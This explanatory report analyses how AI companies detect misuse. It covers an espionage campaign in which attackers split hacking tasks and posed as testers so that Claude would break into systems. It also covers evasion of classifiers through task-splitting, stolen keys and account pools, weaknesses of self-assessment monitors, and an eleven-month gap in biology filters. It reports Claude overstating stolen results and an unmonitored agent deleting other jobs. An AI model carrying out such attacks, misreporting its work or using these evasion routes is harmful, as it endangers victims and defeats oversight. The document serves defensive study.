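The attackers chose the targets themselves. Software they had built then directed Claude to examine each target's systems, find weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In its shorter announcement of the same name, Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

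Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It based this on the pace and pattern of the requests and couldn't see what the attackers did without Claude, so the true share may be lower. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but doesn't say which system detected it or how long the campaign had been running by then. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

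### Why checks on single exchanges missed it

The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences. Real testers make the same requests, often with the same open-source tools. The attackers also divided the work, which removed most of the remaining clues to their intent. Their software kept track of the whole operation and gave each Claude agent a single task, such as checking whether a password worked, without explaining its purpose.

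A trained model and an exchange classifier can both use the whole conversation, but here the conversation didn't contain the attackers' plan. A wider safety margin would have blocked many security professionals too.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a later case in which an Iranian operator used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the operator divided the work into small tasks spread over several sessions.

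Sometimes the harmful part never appears in a conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. No single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them to send messages.

A company can find evidence of this kind of misuse by looking at the activity across one or more accounts. At the peak of the espionage campaign, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person working by hand. Claude also read far more than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen data. The order of the tasks can also be evidence, because a security tester might scan a network and break into it but is much less likely to then copy private databases and sort them by intelligence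 value.

Other evidence comes from links between accounts, such as shared infrastructure, or from outside the service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had also reportedly sent phishing messages.

Most of these signals are weak by themselves, because plenty of legitimate companies run automated agents quickly and around the clock. Together they can be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 accounts doing security work belongs to an attacker. A request to scan a network is equally common among attackers and testers, so it doesn't change the odds. But rapid activity against many unrelated organisations is 100 times as common among attackers, and copying and sorting private data in bulk is 500 times as common. If these two signals are independent, the odds that an account showing both belongs to an attacker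 are

(1 / 9,999) × 100 × 500 ≈ 5 to 1

which is a probability of about 83%. Real signals overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. A firm that runs automated tests for dozens of clients might show both signals, and somebody should investigate before banning it.

### What Anthropic has found since

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons research. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was a distillation attempt.

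This is only weak evidence that Fable's stronger safeguards kept attackers away, because Fable was available for only about two of those nine months. Two other cases are better evidence. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity answers to train its own models. It gave up after the safeguards made the answers less useful, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on its stronger models. Good real-time filters seem to push some misuse towards less protected models, where account-level detection has to catch more of it.

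A block by a real-time filter can also prompt a wider investigation. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The classifier had already blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

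People may also reveal in one conversation what they hide in another. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, which looked mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Anthropic found two of the nine propaganda operations in the report through outside tips. One tip came from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its own service.

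### Cases from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

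The refusal didn't stop the campaign. The status reports were more useful to investigators, even though editing a report is harmless in itself. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI banned the user and found posts that matched the anti-Takaichi campaign, though hardly anyone had engaged with them.

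OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The company's evidence was the users' language, their work reports, and posts on X that matched text ChatGPT had written. The posts attracted little attention, so the bans probably prevented little immediate harm.

Banning an account may have little effect on an organisation that uses AI for only part of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a fake research centre that Russian operatives used to influence politics in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre had recruited local staff who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Much of what it published was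 their own research, which they could have continued without ChatGPT.

Google has found some of the same patterns as Anthropic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who falsely told Gemini they were doing professional security research. APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. One of those prompts might look like a defender's question, but thousands of them suggest that someone is building a collection of attacks. Google disables malicious accounts, but it has found groups that automate the creation of new ones.

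### When the harm comes before the ban

The main objection to account-level detection is that it may work only after the damage is done. The espionage group had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic stopped it. Other attackers work faster. In one 2026 case, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a review the next morning would have come too late.

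Several of the cases that Anthropic reported in September had results that no ban could undo:

| Who used Claude | What they used it for | What a ban couldn't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Stealing data for extortion | The theft of over a terabyte from one technology provider |
| A French-speaking activist | Breaking into political parties, media and their suppliers | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
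| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | A simulation toolkit that works without Claude |
| A consultant in Mali | Building a phone surveillance platform for state intelligence | The finished platform, which runs on local AI models |

The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude, and mixed their own requests with the real owners' traffic. In such cases, account-level detection has to distinguish between two users of the same account.

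How long a ban delays attackers depends on how quickly they can return. Suppose a campaign needs 60 days of work and the ban comes on day 20. If the attackers can't get another account or use another model, the ban prevents the remaining 40 days. If they return within three days, it delays them by at most three days. The operator of the virologists' platform regained access within days and later used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Bans do more to slow attackers who are still looking for a jailbreak or who have no spare accounts.

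A company could ban people sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but it would then ban more innocent users. This judgement can be difficult, as in Anthropic's biology cases. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it banned several of them for using Claude from unsupported countries. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

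### What late detection still buys

Even a late investigation can help the victims. Anthropic found evidence that the espionage group had handed its access to compromised systems to other teams, which could have kept using it without Claude even if the group's accounts were banned. A victim who is warned can change the stolen passwords and look for hidden ways back in. The attackers had told Claude to keep detailed records of what they had stolen, which presumably helped Anthropic work out whom to warn.

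Late detection is also more useful when the harm builds up slowly. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose operators were building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The project was still in the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had used the later stages against real people.

Anthropic also says it disrupted a French advertising agency's propaganda network before the network could build a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Most of them attracted little interest, possibly because they were unconvincing, so it is hard to credit the ban with keeping the audience small.

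The third benefit is training data, because a confirmed case gives a company examples that its researchers might never have invented. Anthropic used what it learned from the espionage campaign to improve its cybersecurity classifiers. In 2026 it used its findings on weapons projects to update its safeguards and launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. It hasn't published catch rates from before and after these changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

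If a company labels every password check in the espionage campaign as harmful and uses those examples to train a classifier that judges one exchange at a time, the classifier may start blocking ordinary system administrators. The same examples are probably more useful for training a monitor that reads many exchanges together, because the attackers divided their work into separate tasks, and the combination of those tasks set them apart.

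### How much goes unnoticed

All of these cases are successes that the companies chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. The two propaganda operations that came to light through outside tips suggest that Anthropic's own systems miss some operations, but the published cases don't show what share.

To estimate a miss rate, a company would need to know about some of the attackers in advance. It could hire people to pose as ordinary customers and spread a harmful project over several weeks and accounts. The company could then count how many of these people its investigators found. That would be a much harder test than the one OpenAI ran on its biology testers' traffic.

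The cost of account-level detection is also uncertain. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign, but it didn't publish how many people worked on the case during those ten days.

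## Reviewing conversations afterwards: self-assessment, enterprise checks and verified users

Investigators can't read every conversation, so account-level detection needs a cheap way to pick out the ones worth reading. In October 2026, Anthropic described *self-assessment*, a method it has used since June, in which the model that wrote the answer also judges the conversation.

### A verdict after every answer

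*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after Claude finishes an answer, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with a brief verdict on whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see this exchange, and Claude doesn't see it in later turns.

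The method takes little compute because of the *KV cache*, which stores the intermediate results a language model computes for each token, so the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again every time it writes a new one. When Claude finishes an answer, the whole conversation is still in the cache, and Claude only has to read the instruction and write the verdict. A separate classifier would have to read the conversation from the beginning, often along with a long policy.

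That would mean reading almost 20,000 tokens for an average exchange in the sample Anthropic used to estimate the overhead of its first Constitutional Classifiers. The Chinese technology account AI寒武纪 (2026) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* that self-assessment adds about ten tokens of output and less than 2% to the model's compute. Those figures are consistent, since ten tokens is about 1.6% of the sample's average answer. The one-sentence reason would take more than ten tokens, so the estimate presumably covers only the coded part of the verdict.

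Constitutional Classifiers++ adds about 1% to compute but covers only CBRN weapons, while self-assessment covers every kind of misuse. Self-assessment saves compute only if it runs immediately, while the conversation is still cached, because Anthropic needs that memory for other users. If Anthropic wanted to recheck last month's conversations under a new policy, it would have to pay for Claude to reread them.

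Anthropic trained Claude to write these verdicts in two stages. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first read the full safety rules and wrote example verdicts for Claude to imitate. This training penalised only mistakes in the verdict, so Claude learned to judge harmful conversations without also learning to produce them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, labelling the harm and any refusal correctly, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

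### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model working from written instructions.

A 1% false positive rate is far too high for a system that sends every flag to a person. The invented service with 10 million exchanges a day has 500,000 conversations of 20 exchanges each, so self-assessment would flag about 5,000 harmless conversations every day. If the 100 harmful exchanges were all in different conversations and self-assessment caught 78 of them, about 1.5% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers would need the priority scores, or some way of combining flags, to decide where to start.

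The catch rate improves quickly as models become more capable. Anthropic tested four sizes of model at the same false positive rate, and the smallest caught about 16% of violations while the largest caught 96%. (The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures presumably come from different tests.) This supports the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is a capability, so stronger models are better at it. With self-assessment, a company gets a better detector whenever it releases a better model, although it presumably still has to train each one to write verdicts.

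Claude can also recognise kinds of misuse that were missing from its training examples. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, the catch rate in the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80–90% or higher. This ability is useful when attackers keep inventing new schemes, and a probe trained on fixed categories usually lacks it.

The 78% is a rate of agreement with a stronger classifier, which may differ from the share of misuse that self-assessment catches. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Its true catch rate is 62% if it misses all of the other 200, and 72% if it catches half of them. The true rate could also be higher than 78%, because some of the conversations that only the stronger classifier flagged may have been harmless.

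Claude also learned to write verdicts by copying a stronger model. If the stronger model misses some kind of misuse, Claude may learn to miss it too, and a test against a similar model wouldn't reveal the problem. A better test would use conversations that experts had labelled without seeing either model's verdict. That would be slow and expensive, because misuse is rare and the experts would have to read many harmless conversations to find it.

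The cases that self-assessment has found in use are therefore more convincing than the 78%. According to AI寒武纪, it found that a single customer of Anthropic's programming interface had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led investigators to a group that was using Claude Code to automate "pig-butchering" scams, in which criminals win a victim's trust over weeks before stealing their savings. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. These cases show that it can catch misuse the other methods don't, but not how much misuse goes undetected by all of them.

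### A model that judges its own answer

A model asked to report on a conversation may have just been fooled by the user, a problem O'Shei (2026) calls a circular dependency in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. With self-assessment, the model rereads the same persuasive text. If a user has convinced Claude that they are an authorised security tester, Claude may well give that as its reason for a low priority score. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker wrote the prompt to persuade the main model, and it may have no effect on the classifier.

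But models are often better at judging an answer than at writing one, as the BELLS tests showed. Claude also has more evidence after answering than before. A request may have looked harmless, while the finished answer is plainly malicious software.

Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a real-time filter that could block an answer, but it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. AI寒武纪 attributes this to attackers being able to see which messages the filter blocks and reword them until one gets through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where the attacker can't tell whether Claude has flagged the conversation.

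That explanation is plausible but not completely reassuring. Since more than half of the attacks succeeded, some prompts must make Claude give a harmful answer and then judge the conversation acceptable. Hiding the verdict makes such prompts harder to find deliberately, but it doesn't help against someone who copies one or finds one by luck. That person would still have to keep using it without ever triggering a flag.

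A company therefore shouldn't replace its separate classifiers with self-assessment. It can run both, since the extra check uses under 2% of compute. O'Shei expects companies to do this, using self-assessment to catch subtle misuse spread over several turns, alongside fixed controls that no prompt can override.

### Counting flags across an account

Every night, Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation and sends its safety team the accounts that had several high-risk flags in one day.

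Suppose a company investigates any account with at least three flags in 100 conversations. If each harmless conversation has a chance *p* of a false flag, independently of the others, the chance that a harmless user reaches three is

P(3 or more) = 1 − (1 − p)^100 − 100p(1 − p)^99 − 4,950p²(1 − p)^98

The three subtracted terms are the chances of getting no flags, exactly one and exactly two. At a false positive rate of 1%, the result is about 8%, so the company would wrongly investigate about 79,000 out of a million harmless users. At 0.05%, the result is about 0.002%, or about 20 users. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of 20 therefore cuts wrong investigations by a factor of about 4,000.

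This calculation assumes that false flags are spread evenly over all users, which they aren't. If 30 of a virologist's 100 conversations are about growing or modifying viruses, and a classifier wrongly flags 10% of those, the virologist has about a 59% chance of reaching three flags.

| User | Conversations at risk | Chance of a flag on each | Chance of three or more flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical user, weaker classifier | 100 | 1% | 8% |
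| Typical user, stronger classifier | 100 | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| Virologist | 30 | 10% | 59% |
| Attacker with a good disguise | 30 | 10% | 59% |

Flag counts cannot distinguish the virologist from the attacker in the last row of the table, who disguises 30 harmful requests well enough that the classifier catches only one in ten. Raising the limit to six flags would lower the chance of an investigation to about 7% for both. The company has to use other evidence to tell them apart, such as the content of the conversations or the identity of the user.

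The limit also has to depend on the size of the account. A business with 10,000 conversations a day would get about 100 false flags a day at a 1% false positive rate, so it would always be over a limit of three. An unusual increase in its flags would be a better reason to investigate.

Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. A pool of 5,000 accounts, about the size of the Alibaba pool that Anthropic banned, could collect 10,000 flags without any account getting more than two. The AI company has to work out which accounts belong together before it can add up their flags.

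### The privacy cost of looking back

Many businesses send Anthropic confidential material and have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or Claude's answers after Claude has responded. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, so it can count their flags. But if it has discarded the text, its staff can't read a virologist's conversations to find out why they were flagged so often, or search old conversations for a pattern that nobody knew about at the time.

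Anthropic decided that this wasn't enough for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Anthropic or its cloud partner must keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, on every platform that offers the models. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched. It changed nothing for consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

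Anthropic's reason is that some attacks, like the 2025 espionage campaign, are visible only across many requests. An attacker may also send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work.

Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it. They can't alter the log that records their access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even those of customers with zero-retention agreements.

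Businesses objected strongly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers who wanted the new models couldn't opt out. The rule also caused problems beyond the loss of privacy for businesses such as banks and hospitals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a company that lets Anthropic store its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Some companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models.

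### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement of 1 September as a retreat after this pushback. The company said it would let businesses keep the stored conversations themselves, through a system called *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic accepted a gap of several months in monitoring it had called necessary in June, though only for approved customers.

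EFS entered public beta in November. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. On some cloud platforms, the provider runs the monitoring instead.

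When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can retrieve and load into its usual monitoring software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations. The customer's own staff look up the conversation text and investigate, as Abdullahi (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

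| | Zero retention | 30-day retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations go | Not stored, with exceptions for flagged text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's own cloud account |
| Search for patterns across requests | Very limited | Yes | Yes |
| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer |
| Access to Fable and Mythos models | Only with Anthropic's special permission | Yes, subject to each model's own limits | Yes, for eligible organisations |

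This arrangement suits a business whose credentials have been stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives such thefts as one reason for monitoring, because they are hard to detect without knowing what normal traffic looks like. The business has a strong incentive to act on the warning. It also knows which employees were supposed to be testing a system that week, so it can probably dismiss a false alarm faster than Anthropic could.

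EFS is much less effective if the customer is the one misusing the model, or if its security team ignores the report. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations reduces the first risk, since a bank is less likely than an anonymous account to be running a fraud, but it does little about the second. An attacker who has stolen credentials from five companies might also appear in five separate Safety Cases, with each company's security team seeing only its own.

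Anthropic also gives up the chance to train its classifiers on conversations under EFS, so a bank's security team may learn from a new kind of attack on the bank without the safeguards improving for anyone else.

Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is, which makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by working slowly. If the window were 30 days and the system needed three suspicious conversations to raise an alarm, an attacker who held one every 20 days would never trigger it. Someone developing a biological weapon over months might be able to work that slowly, but a criminal using a stolen password usually couldn't, because the owner might change it.

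Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for their own storage and for the staff who investigate flags, so the cost of review moves from Anthropic's safety budget to theirs. Customers also lose some features, such as the ability to submit new batch jobs, in which Claude processes many requests together without an immediate answer.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. In August it announced a system called Private Safety Processing. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, this system also lets customers store the data on their own infrastructure.

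### Paying to find out who the user is

A company can also spend money on verifying who its users are before they ask anything, then let verified users do work that it blocks for everyone else. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is meant for researchers whose work the biology filters would otherwise block, and OpenAI offers verified users trusted access in biology and cybersecurity.

Verifying users can reduce review time as well as false positives. Suppose a virology laboratory has 20 scientists who each get three false flags a month, and each flag takes five minutes to review. That adds up to five hours of review a month. If checking the laboratory takes ten hours and removes most of these flags, it will have saved more time than it took after a little over two months. The scientists also get answers that the filters would have withheld, which probably matters far more to them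 than the review time.

Verification separates users into groups with different levels of risk. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want help with advanced virology, and ten intend harm. A check rejects nine of those ten but also turns away 99 of the 990 honest researchers, perhaps because they lack the right documents.

| | Honest | Intending harm | Share intending harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
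| Verified | 891 | 1 | About 1 in 900 |
| Not verified | 99 | 9 | 1 in 12 |

The company can now loosen its filters for the first group with much less risk. But the 99 honest people in the second group still face the strict filters, and they are worse off than before the programme because a flag on one of their accounts now looks more suspicious.

Verification is unlikely to exclude people at random. A university or a large drug company can easily prove who it is, but an independent security researcher, a student or a new company may have much less evidence to offer. The organisations with the fewest security staff could therefore get the least help. Forrester made a similar criticism of Mythos 5, which was available only to approved users, saying that the divide between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity" had widened.

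Checks also take time. A scientist can perhaps wait two weeks for approval, but a company that discovers an intruder on a Friday evening needs help analysing the attack that night. Organisations can apply in advance, although those that have never had an emergency are the least likely to think of it. An AI provider could reduce the delay by approving people automatically, but a quick check of an identity document confirms only who someone is, not what they intend to do or whether their employer's project is safe.

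The most serious objection to relying on verified users is that attackers can steal their accounts. If a programme had 5,000 members and attackers stole the credentials of 0.5% of them each year, 25 intruders a year would gain access to work that the filters were supposed to block. Strong login security and monitoring for unusual activity would reduce that number, so a company that pays for verification also has to keep paying for account-level detection.

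A provider can also limit each account to the help its user needs. A vaccine laboratory doesn't need help breaking into computers, and a firm that tests one client's website doesn't need to attack anyone else's. Self-assessment is one way to check this. According to AI寒武纪, an administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction that a customer is authorised to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. Claude then doesn't flag work on that system but still flags attacks on others, so a thief who used the account against a new target would probably attract attention.

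## Whether the layers fail together: the contractor gap and outside tests

Paying for a second layer makes sense only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either can block a request by itself. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests (0.10 × 0.10) get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% get through, as many as with one layer.

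Most real combinations probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of harmful requests carry a disguise that fools every layer, and failures on the other 95% are independent. A layer that misses 10% overall then misses 5.26% of the other requests, and the share that gets past *n* layers is

missed = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526^n

| Layers | Missed if all failures are independent | Missed if 5% of requests fool every layer |
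|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

In the last column, the second layer nearly halves the misses, but the third stops only one more harmful request in 400. The company would do better to spend the third layer's budget on recognising the disguise. OpenAI's checks on prompts and answers for GPT-5.6 overlapped heavily in this way in cybersecurity.

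False positives can add up too. If two layers each wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges, together they flag up to 0.1%. On the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, they produce 10,000 false positives a day if they flag different exchanges and 5,000 if they flag the same ones. The worst combination is two layers that miss the same attacks but flag different harmless users, because the second layer doubles the false positives without catching any more attacks. A cascade blocks only what both stages flag, so it has fewer false positives but misses more attacks.

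### Why layers miss the same attacks

Layers trained on the same examples can share the same gaps. If a company generates the training data for its refusals and its filters from one written policy, any attack the policy omits will be missing from all of that data. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. But similar training data doesn't always lead to similar mistakes. Anthropic's probe and text classifier were trained on similar data and still complemented each other well, probably because the probe uses activations and the classifier uses text.

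A shared base model could have the same effect, since two classifiers built from the same language model may both fail to understand an obscure language or code. The evidence on this is limited. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. One was ShieldGemma, which Google trained specifically for moderation, and the other was the general model with a few examples in its prompt. The prompted model did better against three standard attacks and let none of them succeed on a set of clearly catastrophic requests. Two filters with the same base model can therefore perform quite differently, but the test didn't measure how much their mistakes overlapped.

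Attacks that disguise the content are harder to deal with, because the same disguise may work on every layer that reads the text. McKenzie and colleagues tried to limit this by using output filters that never receive the user's prompt, so a prompt that fools the input filter can't directly fool the output filter too. Anthropic instead moved to exchange classifiers, which read the prompt and output together, and these did better in its bug bounties than the separate filters had. The extra context seems to have helped more than the loss of independence hurt, at least against those participants.

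A company could have some of both by running a small output-only filter next to the exchange classifier. This would take very little compute on a service with long inputs and short answers.

### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Layers can also fail together because someone has switched them off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that this had happened on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers for training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking biology classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

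The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the people and systems that review suspicious traffic afterwards. Blocking and later review were nominally separate layers. If each had a 1% chance of being off on a given route into the model, and they failed independently, both would be off on one route in 10,000. If a single setting with the same 1% chance turned off both, they would be off together on one route in 100.

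The setting couldn't remove refusal training, which is part of the model's weights, though contractors may sometimes have worked with versions that hadn't finished that training. The other remaining barrier was the vetting of contractors by outside vendors, many of which had no screening that would have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a *red-teamer*, someone who attacks the model to find its weaknesses.

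There were no classifier records that could have revealed the gap. The gap ended in the same month that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms, so one investigation may have led to the other. In the second case, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

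### What the review of the traffic found

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

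That is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence about an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job. If three of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 22% chance of including any. Sonnet 5 may also have missed disguised requests, especially if it judged people's messages without seeing the answers.

Anthropic's other reason for thinking the risk was small is that the conversations were mostly short, while its threat model assumes weeks of repeated help (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). But the 50,000 people averaged 2,660 exchanges each, or 133 million in total, and one person can spread a long series of questions across many short conversations. To rule this out, a reviewer would have to read each contractor's conversations together.

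Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is riskier than a single exchange but thinks one exchange could still matter a great deal. Someone who has solved every problem but one needs only that answer. Such people are probably rare, but a review that looks for long projects would tend to miss them.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It had published the first estimate while the gap was still open, and it now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The higher rating doesn't depend on anyone having misused the access. An estimate that assumed the classifiers were working was too optimistic if tens of thousands of people were using the models without them. Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it hasn't found.

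Mowshowitz thinks this is the right concern. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than a jailbreak that fooled them.

### The cost of checking that every layer is on

Published tests of a classifier measure how well it works when it is running. The share of misuse that gets through also depends on where it runs:

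missed = u + (1 − u) × m

Here *u* is the share of misuse that arrives by unprotected routes, and *m* is the share the classifier misses on protected routes. If *u* is 2% and *m* is 1%, about 3% of misuse gets through. Halving *m* would reduce this to about 2.5%, while closing the unprotected routes would reduce it to 1%. The formula understates the danger, because an attacker who finds an unprotected route can send everything through it.

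Part of the safety budget should go to checking for such routes, and some of these checks take very little compute. The contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day. Even the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's later classifiers would mean about 200 flags a day, and red-teamers would presumably have triggered many more. If the classifiers had been working, a day with no flags would have been practically impossible. An automatic alarm for busy routes with no flags could have exposed the problem on the first day instead of after eleven months.

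An alarm like this needs enough traffic to work. For quieter routes, a company can send test requests that the classifier should block, then confirm that it does and that the record reaches the review system. Ten test requests an hour on each of 20 routes would come to 4,800 a day, or about 0.05% of the invented service's traffic.

Staff time is likely to cost more than the computation. Staff have to keep a list of every route, including contractors' platforms, cloud partners, internal tools and customers with exemptions, and find out why each exception exists. This work grows with the number of routes, so a company with one app and one API has much less to do than a company like Anthropic.

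Other failures in Anthropic's report suggest that gaps of this kind are common. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data were misconfigured for several model generations before anyone noticed. In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring started a group of agents on a sensitive computing cluster. According to rud.is, Anthropic noticed them only after one had deleted many other jobs. Neither case involved customer misuse, but in both, an existing safeguard wasn't working where it was needed.

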